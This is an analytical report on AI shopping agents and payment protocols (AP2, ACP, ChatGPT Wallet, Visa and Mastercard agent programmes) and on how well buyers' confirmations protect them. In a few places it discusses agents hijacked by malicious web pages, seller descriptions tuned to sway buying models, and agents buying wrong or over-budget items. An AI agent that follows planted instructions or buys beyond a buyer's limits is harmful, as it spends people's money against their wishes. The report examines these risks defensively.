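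The same difficulty arises with one of the autonomous purchases in AP2's documentation, a request for two concert tickets under $1,000, "close to the main stage". An amount range can express the price, but none of the ten limits can express closeness to the stage unless the agent lists acceptable seats or sections by code. The buyer would then be approving the agent's interpretation of "close", so seeing the seats on a map before signing would help her.

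In all these cases the agent can either substitute something checkable for the wish and show the buyer the substitute, or keep the wish to itself and apply it when choosing among the permitted carts. The second method may well get the buyer better shoes, but no one else can check that the agent took her wish into account.

### What can change after signing

A mandate stays the same while the buyer's circumstances change. On the third day of the week she might injure her knee, receive running shoes as a present, or buy a pair in town, and the agent could still complete a valid purchase on the fifth day. A short expiry leaves less time for this to happen.

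Prices can also change. If a sale on Friday cuts the price of all three approved listings to $60, an agent that bought on Tuesday at $84 still obeyed every limit. A ceiling of $120 lets the agent pay any price below it, and AP2 has no limit that means "wait for the lowest price this week". "Within 7 days" is ambiguous too, because the mandate's expiry and the execution date restrict when the agent buys and pays but don't guarantee that the shoes arrive within the week.

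The ten limits also don't cover returns. In an autonomous purchase, the agent signs after seeing the shop's terms, and it could accept a pair sold as non-refundable. This is a serious problem for someone who asked for comfortable shoes and may find that they aren't.

### Services that buy at a target price

Both Google and Amazon launched price-triggered buying in November 2025. The two services look alike, but they treat the last confirmation in opposite ways.

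In Google's version, the buyer tracks a product, chooses the size and colour, and sets the price she wants to pay. According to Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, Google notifies her when the price falls within her budget, and buys only after she confirms the purchase and the delivery details. In March 2026, Google's help page described a review page showing the product, the shop, the address, the card, and the old, new and target prices. She taps "Buy for me with GPay", and an agent completes the order on the shop's website.

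The target price excludes delivery and tax, so a pair of shoes that reaches a $90 target can cost more than $90. The notification includes an estimate of the total, and the buyer can refuse if the extras are too high. After she confirms, the agent buys only if the final price is no higher than that estimate. This rule is more flexible than a closed mandate under AP2, which fails even when the price drops.

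By June 2026, Google had removed the price-tracking steps from this page but kept the rule about the confirmed total, so the price-triggered route may have moved or ended. In March, Google told anyone who received the wrong item to contact Google, but in June it told them to contact the shop. Google's Universal Cart, launched in the US in October, also tracks price drops (Ganapathy, 2026, *An intelligent new shopping cart*).

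Amazon's Auto Buy feature drops the final confirmation. A buyer can tell Amazon's shopping assistant, then called Rufus, to buy a set of dumbbells when the price falls to $25. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested the feature at its launch and found that the buyer confirms the pricing details in advance by ticking a box labelled "Auto Buy". ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* reports that the assistant checks the price every 30 minutes and orders with the default card and address. Amazon then tells the buyer that it has placed the order, and the buyer has 24 hours to cancel. A request stays active for up to six months unless the buyer cancels it.

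According to a community post on Slickdeals, the buyer must also be a Prime member, each request covers one unit of one product, and coupons don't apply. The post also reports a maximum of 200 active requests and says that buyers cancel orders under "Your Orders". Amazon (2026) renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May and still listed auto-buy among its features in November.

| | Google, as described in March 2026 | Amazon Auto Buy |
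|---|---|---|
| What the buyer sets | Product, options such as size and colour, target price | Product, target price or discount |
| Last confirmation | Yes, on a review page | No |
| If she misses the notification | Google buys nothing | The order goes ahead |
| Cancelling the order | Through the shop | Through Amazon, within 24 hours |

In AP2's terms, Google's service is close to a direct purchase that starts with a price alert, and Auto Buy is an autonomous purchase, though Amazon's descriptions don't mention AP2 mandates. With Auto Buy, the buyer knows exactly which headphones she will get, but not when. The order might arrive five months later, at an address she has since left. She can inspect the actual order during the 24-hour window if she reads the message in time.

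Telling an agent to buy at a percentage discount is riskier than giving it a target price in dollars. Amazon offers "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off" as a sample request. But a discount depends on the price it starts from, and ConsumerAffairs' *‘Alexa+ for Shopping’ can now track prices, compare products* warns that an item marked 25% off may have sold for the same amount two weeks earlier. A buyer can avoid this problem by checking the price history and naming a dollar figure.

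VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Google planned to bring AP2 to its products, starting with its personal agent Gemini Spark. A user would set brands, products and spending limits, and the agent could then buy automatically. But Brown (2026), in *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*, reported that Google promised the agent would not spend money automatically. The two accounts are compatible if Google counts the signed limits as the user's confirmation, or if the agent will ask every time at first and make AP2 purchases later.

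### A considered decision, or consent to the unknown?

Supporters of advance permission can argue that it is the more careful form of consent. A hurried tap on a finished cart may involve less thought than a price chosen the evening before. The buyer sets her price with no countdown timer on the screen, and she can look at a year of price history, consider what the shoes are worth to her, and change her mind before signing. The software then keeps to her limit even if a discount would have tempted her to spend more. ConsumerAffairs recommends price alerts "instead of panic-buying" for roughly this reason.

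This is a good argument for setting a price early, but it doesn't show that the buyer should skip the final confirmation. Google's price tracking also lets her set a price calmly at the start, and it still shows her the order at the end. The reason to skip confirmation is speed. Google's example for AP2 is limited-run tickets that the agent buys the moment they go on sale. A buyer who was asleep then would miss them if she had to confirm. For running shoes that will still be available in the morning, the benefit is mostly convenience.

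The objection is that nobody can give informed approval to a cart that doesn't exist yet. Techlicious likes Auto Buy but makes a milder version of this objection. It says that although the buyer sets the threshold, she has to trust Amazon to charge her card automatically.

In principle, latitude offers a way to judge between the two positions. If the buyer would accept every cart that her limits allow, then her advance approval covers whatever the agent buys, and it matters much less that she hasn't seen the final cart. If she would be happy with only 12 of the 40 listings in the invented example, her limits still permit the other 28, and she is relying on the agent to avoid them. Researchers could measure this by showing people carts drawn from the limits they have just signed and counting how many they refuse. They could repeat the exercise a week later to see how quickly the approval becomes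 out of date. Researchers have tested advance rules in an experiment with 113 people. A person's answers would also depend on the product, since it is much easier to set good limits for printer ink than for a present.

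## Checkout inside chat assistants

A chat assistant can put the product search, the checkout and the confirmation step in one window. ChatGPT began doing this in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the open standard from OpenAI and Stripe. Under ACP, the buyer confirms the purchase in the chat, and a payment token with a spending cap lets the shop charge her card without a signed mandate.

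### From the "Buy" button to the order

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)'s *Architecture* divides a purchase among a buyer, an agent, a seller and a payment provider. The agent's platform, here ChatGPT, both interprets what the buyer wants and draws the checkout screen. AP2 assigns the screen to a separate role that language models can't fill. ACP's outline doesn't make this separation, though a platform can still draw the screen with ordinary code.

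Before any sale, the shop sends OpenAI a product feed, which is a file of descriptions, prices and stock levels. OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a guide for merchants, lets shops update this feed as often as every 15 minutes. It also says that reviews, richer images and "performance signals" improve a product's ranking. The shop therefore supplies some of the evidence that ChatGPT uses to rank its products.

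Suppose a buyer asks for red running shoes, ChatGPT lists several pairs, and she taps "Buy" beside one that costs $94 with delivery. ChatGPT asks the shop to open a checkout session, which is the shop's record of the order in progress. If she picks a different delivery option, ChatGPT sends the change to the shop. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, every reply from the shop contains the whole current cart. The shop calculates the tax and the delivery charge, so the total on her screen doesn't depend on a language model's arithmetic.

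The buyer then confirms the order, the shipping and the payment details. OpenAI sends the buyer's card details and a set of limits to the shop's payment provider, which returns a token. ChatGPT forwards the token to the shop with a request to complete the session. The shop runs its own fraud checks and accepts or declines the order. If it accepts, it charges the card through its usual provider. ChatGPT shows the buyer the result, and the shop sends updates as the order progresses.

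### A token worth up to $94

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* calls the limits on the token an "allowance". For the shoes, it would look like this:

| Field | Value for the shoes | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | One-time | The shop cannot reuse the token for another purchase |
| Maximum amount | 9400 (in cents) | The charge cannot exceed $94 |
| Currency | US dollars | The currency of the charge |
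| Merchant | The shoe shop's identifier | No other shop can use the token |
| Checkout session | The session's identifier | The token belongs to this order |
| Expiry | A date and time | The shop has to charge the card before then |

The payment provider enforces these limits. If the shop tries to charge $99, the provider should refuse. If the price drops to $89, the same token still works, because the allowance only sets a maximum. A closed mandate under AP2 would fail in both cases, and the buyer would have to confirm again on screen.

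The allowance identifies the session but has no field for the goods, which are listed on the shop's systems. If the shop replaced red shoes with blue ones at the same price, the change would be detectable from AP2's hash but not from the token.

OpenAI must also send the provider at least one risk signal, which is a score with a recommended action. The specification defines only one type, for card testing, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers. A good score is evidence that the card isn't stolen, but it doesn't indicate whether the buyer wanted the item.

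The 2026 version described in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* still supports only one-time allowances, so an agent cannot use this kind of token as a standing permission to shop. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists a newer version from April 2026 and names Meta as a third company behind the standard. The protocol now also covers "delegate authentication", which lets an agent act on a buyer's behalf with a particular business.

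### Who can prove that the buyer said yes

After an ACP purchase, the evidence of the buyer's approval is spread across several companies. OpenAI ran the screen on which she confirmed, so it holds any direct record of her tap. The shop has the session, the final order and ChatGPT's request to complete it. The payment provider has the allowance. If she paid with Link, Stripe's digital wallet, her Link account also has an entry for the purchase. According to Link's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*, the entry shows the shop's name and that the purchase went "via" ChatGPT.

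The payment request has no field for the buyer's signature. It can carry a digital signature that helps the payment provider detect whether the message from OpenAI was forged or altered. The shop infers that the buyer approved the purchase because ChatGPT asked it to complete the order.

Under AP2, the shop can keep a signed mandate for the exact cart and show it to others, even if only the agent's company signed it. Under ACP, the shop needs OpenAI's records to prove that the buyer tapped to confirm the purchase.

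ACP leaves refunds and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a dispute) to the shop and its payment provider. The shop therefore has to answer the buyer's complaint, even though OpenAI, which isn't the seller, has the best evidence that she confirmed the purchase.

### Why Instant Checkout closed

Instant Checkout opened to logged-in ChatGPT users in the US, including those on the free plan. They could buy one item at a time from US Etsy sellers, and OpenAI announced that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". OpenAI withdrew the feature in March 2026, after about five months. Lumar, a website-analysis company, cites a Forrester estimate from February that roughly 30 merchants had gone live.

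The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body for open agent standards, reports that OpenAI narrowed its focus to product discovery and gave merchants more room to run their own checkout. AAIF concludes from this that new protocols have to work with the commerce systems merchants have spent years building. AAIF has an interest in that conclusion, but the protocol's requirements support it. OpenAI had promised that a shop already using Stripe could accept agent payments with "as little as one line of code", but that line covered only the payment. The shop also had to supply the product feed and connect its checkout so that ChatGPT could open, change and complete sessions.

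Because so few shops took part, the closure is poor evidence about what buyers wanted, and it doesn't show that they objected to the confirmation step. They may have disliked paying inside a chat, or they may not have found the products they were looking for.

The change sent buyers back to the merchant's own checkout, though they could still compare products in ChatGPT. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) dates ChatGPT's redesigned pages for finding and comparing products to the same March.

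### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works through "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the wallet is open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US who are at least 18 and have an eligible US-issued card.

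The buyer adds a card once. When a dot (an AI agent) is ready to buy something, an approval screen shows her the items, the total and the card. She must approve every purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a payment token, and neither the dot nor the shop sees her real card number. Each approval leaves a record of what she allowed the dot to buy.

The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date. It works with existing checkouts, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), so shops avoid much of the work that Instant Checkout required. They still have to allow the agent to buy, and shops that have spent years blocking automated buyers now have to distinguish the ones they want from the rest. OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for signing automated requests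 so that a website can verify who sent them. Even if a shop does this, a fraud filter may decline a legitimate order.

The security check protects the buyer from an agent that acts without her approval. An agent hijacked by a malicious web page can fill a cart, but it should not get a token unless she approves. The check does little to stop her from approving the wrong cart in a hurry.

OpenAI expects users "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" over time, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Users would set spending limits, product categories or time periods and approve such purchases in advance, which would be close to an open mandate. In 2025, OpenAI had promised that users would confirm each step, but only for "this early stage".

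### Handing the last step back to the buyer

Google developed a competing standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), with Shopify and several large retailers. It lets an assistant build the cart and prepare the checkout. According to Agentic Portal's *Checkout Capability*, the buyer has to finalise the checkout herself on a trusted screen, unless the shop and the assistant support AP2 mandates. These signed mandates let an agent complete the purchase without her.

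UCP also covers purchases that the assistant cannot complete. When a checkout needs "escalation", the *Schema Reference* requires the shop to supply a link so that the buyer can take over where the agent stopped. The checkout stays open for six hours unless the shop sets another time, so a cart that an agent fills at midnight may expire before the buyer wakes up.

### A veto is not a choice

UCP and ChatGPT Wallet both let the buyer refuse an order. But even if she reads every word on the screen, being able to refuse one offer helps her less than being able to choose among several.

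A simple calculation shows how much less. Let *v* be the most she would pay for a pair of shoes if she knew all about it, and *p* its price. Her gain from buying is *v* − *p*, and her gain from buying nothing is zero. In this invented example, the assistant has found four pairs:

| Pair | Worth to her (*v*) | Price (*p*) | Gain (*v* − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $110 | $70 | $40 |
| B | $120 | $94 | $26 |
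| C | $100 | $95 | $5 |
| D | $80 | $90 | −$10 |

If she sees all four, she picks A. If the assistant shows her only C, she accepts because C is better than going without shoes, and she ends up $35 worse off than with A. Her veto would help her only against D, which is worse than buying nothing. In general, a careful buyer with a veto can avoid any purchase that is worse than none, but she can still miss out on up to the whole gain from the best offer.

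She can refuse C and ask for something else, but another search takes time and is worthwhile only if she suspects that a much better pair exists. If she asks again, the assistant also decides what she sees next.

Whether a shopper has a choice depends on the options she sees before she confirms a purchase. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT could list several products for her to choose from before she tapped "Buy". A dot can do the searching itself and come back with one cart, though the final screen might look almost the same. An assistant could restore some of the choice by showing two or three close alternatives next to the cart, with the reason it rejected each. She would still depend on it to pick the alternatives fairly.

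Assistants leave some offers out of their comparisons because the sellers don't let agents buy. Amazon doesn't let outside agents buy on its platform, and United Airlines announced the week the wallet launched that it would block agents from booking tickets. A buyer who relies on the agent to complete the purchase may never hear of the best price if it is at a shop that blocks agents.

### How agents choose when nobody is watching

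How much the buyer loses by having only a veto depends on how well the agent chooses. If it reliably picked pair A, she would lose nothing by not seeing the others. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that agents often choose for reasons she wouldn't endorse.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had AI models buy from it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, number of reviews and promotional labels, so they could measure how each feature changed the agent's choice while holding the product itself constant.

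All the models favoured the top row of the page, although they differed in which column they preferred. The position of a pair of shoes could therefore determine whether it sold. The models were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those endorsed by the platform. They responded to price, ratings and reviews in the same direction as people do, but some responded far more strongly than others, so two buyers who wanted the same thing could get different shoes because they used different assistants.

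The researchers also tested how sellers might adapt by having another AI agent make small changes to a product's description to appeal to the buying models. In some cases the product gained a substantial share of sales, although it was no better than before. A buyer who sees only the final cart can check the description, but she can't tell whether its wording is why the agent chose the product.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a whole market in which AI agents for simulated customers searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers had set what each customer wanted and would pay, so they could compare the agents' purchases with the best available ones.

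The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them ideal matches, but they did much worse with more realistic searches and larger markets. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. An agent that does this brings its buyer an acceptable early offer, which the buyer may well approve because it meets the request.

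Both experiments used simulated shops and models that are now more than a year old, so the exact figures may not hold for current assistants. They measured how the agents chose, without a person approving the purchase, so they don't show how much a buyer loses by seeing only the agent's pick. Measuring that would require showing some people only the pick and others all the offers, then comparing what they buy.

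### What the assistant's company earns

An agent can also make a worse choice for the buyer because that choice earns its operator more. With Instant Checkout, merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase. Buyers paid nothing extra, and OpenAI said the fee did not influence its product results.

OpenAI did not favour products with Instant Checkout when ranking products, but when several merchants sold the same product, it considered whether each one offered Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the main seller. OpenAI's reason was the user's experience, and a buyer may prefer a shop where she can pay in two taps, but that shop would also pay OpenAI a fee. A buyer who saw that shop at the top could not tell how much its price and its checkout had each contributed to its position.

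OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet for now, according to a CNBC report that Constantin cites. While that remains true, OpenAI earns no commission by steering a dot towards a particular shop or a more expensive pair of shoes. The approval screen shows the items, the total and the card. If commissions returned, the screen would also have to list them for the buyer to know.

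## The card networks' agent programmes

ChatGPT Wallet gets its payment tokens from the card networks, and Visa and Mastercard offer similar tokens to other companies that build shopping agents. Every card payment passes through a network on its way to the issuing bank, so the network can refuse a payment that breaks the buyer's spending limit, even if her agent has gone wrong. But the network receives little information about the goods, so it can protect her from overspending more easily than from buying the wrong thing.

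### Visa Intelligent Commerce, from card to purchase

Visa Intelligent Commerce is a set of services that developers build into their agents. Visa says the product is still in development, and its *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) covers a pilot version, so the details may vary between agents.

Suppose a buyer wants black running shoes in size 10.5 for no more than $200.

1. She adds her card to the agent's app. The issuing bank may accept her device straight away, or first ask her to prove that the card is hers, for example with a one-time code by text message.
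2. She creates a passkey on her phone. Visa issues a token for the card that only this agent can use.
3. She tells the agent what she wants. The agent turns her request into a payment instruction with a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description, and she approves the instruction with her passkey.
4. The agent finds a pair for $160 and asks Visa for payment credentials, meaning a card number, expiry date and security code for this purchase. It must tell Visa the shop's name, country and web address, and the total.
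5. Visa checks the agent's digital signature and compares the request with the instruction. If they match, Visa releases the credentials.
6. The agent types the credentials into the shop's guest checkout, as a person would, or sends them over a data connection.
7. The shop's payment request reaches Visa's network. Visa checks that it comes from the shop, and for the amount, that the agent named in step 4. The issuing bank then approves or declines the payment.
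8. The agent reports the outcome to Visa, which keeps it for any dispute.

The comparison in step 5 stops an agent that openly asks for more than the buyer allowed. The comparison in step 7 stops an agent that asks for $160 and then tries to spend $250, or a shop that charges more than it quoted.

The bank checks the card mainly at the start. According to the guide, the passkey then avoids "repeated calls to the issuer", as long as the buyer keeps using the same card and device.

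### The limits a buyer can set

The guide requires every instruction to include a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description. A preferred shop, a quantity and a repeat schedule are optional. If the buyer doesn't name a shop, the agent can pick one, and Visa's second comparison then only ensures that the money goes to the shop the agent picked.

The guide has no separate field for a type of shop. A buyer who wanted to allow only sports shops would have to rely on the description, which is harder for software to enforce than an amount. The guide also has no field for real-time approval, such as "ask me again before you pay", so the agent's developer decides whether to ask.

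The format allows very wide permissions. The sample in Visa's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* has a maximum of $10,000, a weekly schedule, no preferred shop, and just the word "description" as its description. These are placeholder values, but an agent could send something almost as vague on behalf of a real buyer.

An agent shouldn't be able to loosen the limits by itself. To change an instruction, it must send Visa the result and time of an identity check, as it did for the original.

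### Whether the buyer approves the final purchase

Visa requires the buyer to approve the instruction, but she may do so before she has seen a product. Developers put the passkey check at different points.

In the flow that the payments company Juspay documents, the buyer chooses a product and then uses her passkey, much as in a direct purchase. In Visa's guide, she uses her passkey before the agent shows her any products and then picks one from a list, so the passkey approves her earlier request rather than the product she picks.

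A third version is close to an open mandate. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, a company that connects agents to card networks, describes a flow in which the buyer approves an instruction to spend up to $500 to "plan and book a trip to Europe", valid for about five weeks. The agent's company can then fetch card credentials without showing her the flights or the hotel. A developer could add another confirmation step, but the flow doesn't require one.

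Under Basis Theory's system, the passkey prompt displays either the shop's name or the description of the purchase. A buyer who sees only the shop's name could approve a payment without learning what the agent plans to buy.

Individual agent companies can be stricter. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* reports that Visa and OpenAI promised spending limits, mandatory approval and a restriction to approved retailers when they announced their partnership in June 2026. The same network can therefore support an assistant that asks for approval of every order and another that asks once a month.

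### Proof of who the agent is

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops distinguish shopping agents from the bots they block. Like Web Bot Auth, it relies on signed requests. The company behind the agent registers with Visa. The shop, or a security provider such as Cloudflare or Akamai, can then check the agent's signature against Visa's directory of agents. Visa also checks the signature before releasing credentials.

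A valid signature shows which registered agent sent a request. It doesn't show who the buyer is or whether they wanted the item, and Visa lists identifying the consumer as a separate task. If a malicious web page hijacks a registered agent, the agent may still sign its requests correctly. The shop would see an order from a trusted agent and couldn't tell from the signature that anything was wrong.

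The protocol still helps a buyer, because shops are less likely to block her agent and a misbehaving agent is easier to trace. But evidence of what she wanted has to come from the instruction she approved.

The networks worked on agent identity and risk through the autumn of 2026. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies want to simplify payments for agent platforms and marketplaces. If they succeed, a shop might not need a different way of recognising agents for each network. PYMNTS reports in *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026) that Mastercard added what it calls trust and intelligence services to its programme on 30 September. Better information about an agent can help a bank spot fraud, but the bank can't use it to check which product the buyer asked for.

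### Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard Agent Pay also registers agents and then issues them special payment tokens, which Mastercard calls "agentic tokens". According to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol, "Know Your Agent" registration establishes an agent's identity and permissions before it can pay. A changing verification code fits into the ordinary card fields at checkout, so a shop can accept the token without rewriting its software.

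An agent might pay with whichever card is easiest for it to use instead of the one the buyer prefers. Mastercard wants agents to pay with a tokenised version of the card the buyer chose, so that she keeps its rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

A token identifies a card and an agent, but Mastercard also wants evidence of what the buyer authorised. On 5 March 2026 it published Verifiable Intent, an open format it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes the format as a single record that links the buyer's identity, instructions and resulting purchase.

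Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the draft specification's introduction, divides the record into layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company that provides the buyer's card credential | Details such as her email address and the card's last four digits, and the public key of her device | About a year |
| Instructions | The buyer's device | Either the final cart and payment, or her limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a final cart, 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
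| Action | The agent | The final payment and the final checkout, in separate parts | About 5 minutes |

Each layer names the key that must sign the next one, so an outsider can trace a purchase from the agent back to the buyer's device, and from there to the company that vouched for her. If the buyer approves the final cart herself, the record needs only the identity and instruction layers, and the agent only passes the documents on.

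The format is compatible with AP2 and resembles its mandates, but the instructions must be signed with a key on the buyer's own device. Under AP2, the agent's company can also sign on the buyer's behalf.

As in AP2, the network gets the final payment, the merchant gets the final checkout, and a shared hash links the two. Mastercard calls this "selective disclosure". Fourez says the parties can check further details in a dispute without exposing them more widely. Issuing banks can also use the record to tell an authorised purchase from fraud.

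The record of the result ends with the order, so it can't show whether the right shoes arrived. According to Basis Theory's documentation, its service can forward a report of a payment's outcome to Visa, but the company found no equivalent function to call for Mastercard.

In March, Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months". Some Agent Pay purchases may therefore still lack this record, even though the format has launched.

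American Express, which helped OpenAI build ChatGPT Wallet, usually issues its own cards, so it is often both the network and the bank. In those cases it can see the agent's token and the cardholder's account and spending history, but it learns about the goods only if someone sends it the details.

### A $250 order under a $200 limit

Suppose the buyer has set a limit of $200 and is away from her phone. Her agent tries to buy a $250 pair of shoes.

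| Who could stop it | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Should reject the shoes, but may be faulty or hijacked | The same |
| Network | Can withhold the credentials, or decline a charge that differs from the agent's request | Can compare the final payment with the signed limit and refuse it |
| Issuing bank | Can decline any payment, but its ordinary checks don't include her $200 limit | Can decline any payment, and may be able to use the signed record |
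| Merchant | Sees a card payment and perhaps a trusted agent, but not the limit | Sees the checkout, and can ask for more confirmation |

The network is the most dependable of the four because it only has to compare two numbers. Ordinary code does the comparison, so a hijacked agent can't get a $250 charge past a $200 limit. Under Visa's system, the agent might falsely request credentials for $200, but the shop's $250 charge would then fail the second comparison.

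The bank could still stop the $250 order by accident, for example if the buyer had only $100 in her account. If she had enough money and there was no sign of fraud, the payment to a shoe shop would look normal to the bank. A bank that let customers set a separate limit for agents could enforce it at this stage, as long as it could recognise an agent's token.

The merchant has little reason to intervene. Under Verifiable Intent, it can see that the agent is acting alone and decide to ask the buyer, which Fourez presents as a benefit. But the buyer's price limit belongs to the payment side of the record, as it does in AP2.

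Splitting the order is harder to catch. Suppose the agent buys two pairs at $125 each from different shops. Both payments are below $200, and one Visa instruction can cover purchases from several merchants. The guide has no separate field for a running total, so the buyer's protection depends on how Visa counts purchases under the same instruction. AP2 makes the total explicit with a separate budget limit.

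The limit can also block an order that the buyer would have accepted. If a $190 pair costs $15 to deliver, the payment is $205 and the network should refuse it. The agent would then have to ask her for a higher limit, which is inconvenient but leaves the decision to her.

### A $180 order for the wrong shoes

Suppose the buyer wanted running shoes in size 10.5, but the agent orders trail shoes in size 9 for $180. The order is still below her spending limit and comes from an acceptable shop.

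When an agent asks for credentials, Visa requires it to supply the amount and the merchant, but the product details are optional. If the agent leaves them out, Visa has nothing to compare with the description in the instruction. If it includes them, someone or something still has to judge whether a particular shoe fits the description. Visa's published network controls cover only the merchant and the amount.

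According to the Verifiable Intent introduction, software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, while the product name, brand, colour and size only "provide informational context". The buyer can also sign a list of allowed items, which could help if it identifies the exact product, but not if the agent listed the wrong product and the buyer signed it.

The bank sees an ordinary payment to a shoe shop, and the shop sees an ordinary order for a pair of shoes it sells. The shop doesn't know what the buyer told her agent. Only the buyer and the agent, which made the mistake, are in a good position to notice it.

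Visa (2026) tested how often agents get this part wrong. In its Agentic Commerce Benchmark, released on 5 November, 22 AI models from 12 labs each tried 15 shopping tasks three times, for a total of 990 runs. The customer in each task didn't state every requirement at the start. Someone who asked for a television, for instance, might mention a relative's favourite brand but not their budget or the video formats they needed. To pass, a model had to uncover all the requirements and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable.

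The models failed 42.8% of the runs and still made a purchase in 54% of those failures, or about 23% of all runs. Some of these purchases may have been correct, because a model could also fail by choosing the right product by luck without asking enough questions. Some may have been over budget, and a network could have blocked those. But a spending limit can't stop the purchase of a product that is within budget and has the wrong features.

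The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts and the worst 28.9%, so the buyer's choice of agent makes a large difference. Visa sells services for agents, so it has an interest in showing that agents need better safeguards. The benchmark also stops before checkout, so it can't measure how many bad purchases a buyer would have caught on an approval screen.

If the wrong shoes arrive, Visa's records may help show what happened. The instruction includes a description of the request, which a direct purchase under AP2 lacks. Someone could compare "black running shoes, size 10.5" with the product details, if the agent supplied them. But the agent writes the description, so it has the same weakness as the restated request in AP2's 2025 version.

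### Completed purchases and announcements

Agents have made real purchases under these programmes. On 2 July 2026, Visa (2026) announced that agents in Europe had bought from independent merchants, after earlier tests in shops that Visa controlled. It listed 31 card issuers that had completed such purchases, including Barclays, ING and Revolut, and named four participating merchants: lastminute.com, Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot.

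All transactions in the European programme used a Visa passkey, which also helps banks meet European authentication rules. This shows that cardholders authenticated themselves, but Visa doesn't specify in its announcement whether they did so before or after the agent filled the cart. Visa describes agents that selected items within "consumer-defined parameters", which would fit either order.

The announcement does not include the number of purchases or the refusal rate, though the list of issuers implies at least 31 transactions, one per issuer. The head of lastminute.com called the work a pilot and said it was "early days". The programme is good evidence that the technology works with many banks, but it provides very little evidence about how carefully people approve purchases.

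Basis Theory says Visa's system is live in the US for consumer cards from most banks, with JP Morgan Chase among the exceptions. Basis Theory offers access to Mastercard Agent Pay through a limited waiting list.

Hobart-Williams (2026) reports in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners in October and expected to double that number within months. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said agent purchases would remain "very small in the big scheme" of its business through the 2027 financial year.

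In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. If both figures are right, the average purchase involving an agent was worth about half as much as the average online purchase. The estimate covers "agent-mediated" purchases, so it may include many in which a person approved the final cart.

People seem more willing to let AI help them shop than to let it pay for them. In a Visa survey from September 2026, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. McInerney, Visa's CEO, drew the same distinction that month in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

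Fourez expects that to change as people gain confidence through use, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). But Visa's benchmark suggests that a few good purchases are a poor basis for that confidence, and that buyers still have reason to check each cart. Models often failed a task they had already passed, and they passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time.

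## Whether people who confirm still check

Under both AP2 and ChatGPT Wallet, a direct purchase ends with a confirmation screen. If the cart is wrong, the system relies on the buyer to refuse it, and Visa's benchmark suggests that agents will present wrong carts fairly often. Experiments on coding agents, simulated assistants and online banking give some idea of how often buyers would notice, with results ranging from very poor to moderately reassuring.

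### Why a high approval rate proves little

The easiest number for a company to collect is the approval rate, the share of requests that people accept. When few purchases are wrong, this rate is nearly the same whether people check carefully or not at all. If an agent sends 1,000 purchases for approval and 10 are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.0% of them, while someone who never looks approves 100%.

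A reviewer who refuses ten requests at random also approves 99.0%, the same as the perfect reviewer:

| Reviewer | Right requests refused (of 990) | Wrong requests refused (of 10) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 10 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Refuses ten at random | 9.9 on average | 0.1 on average | 99.0% | 1% |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The catch rate, the share of wrong requests that a reviewer refuses, tells them apart. In general, let *w* be the share of requests that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right requests that the reviewer refuses. Then:

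approval rate = 1 − *wc* − (1 − *w*)*f*

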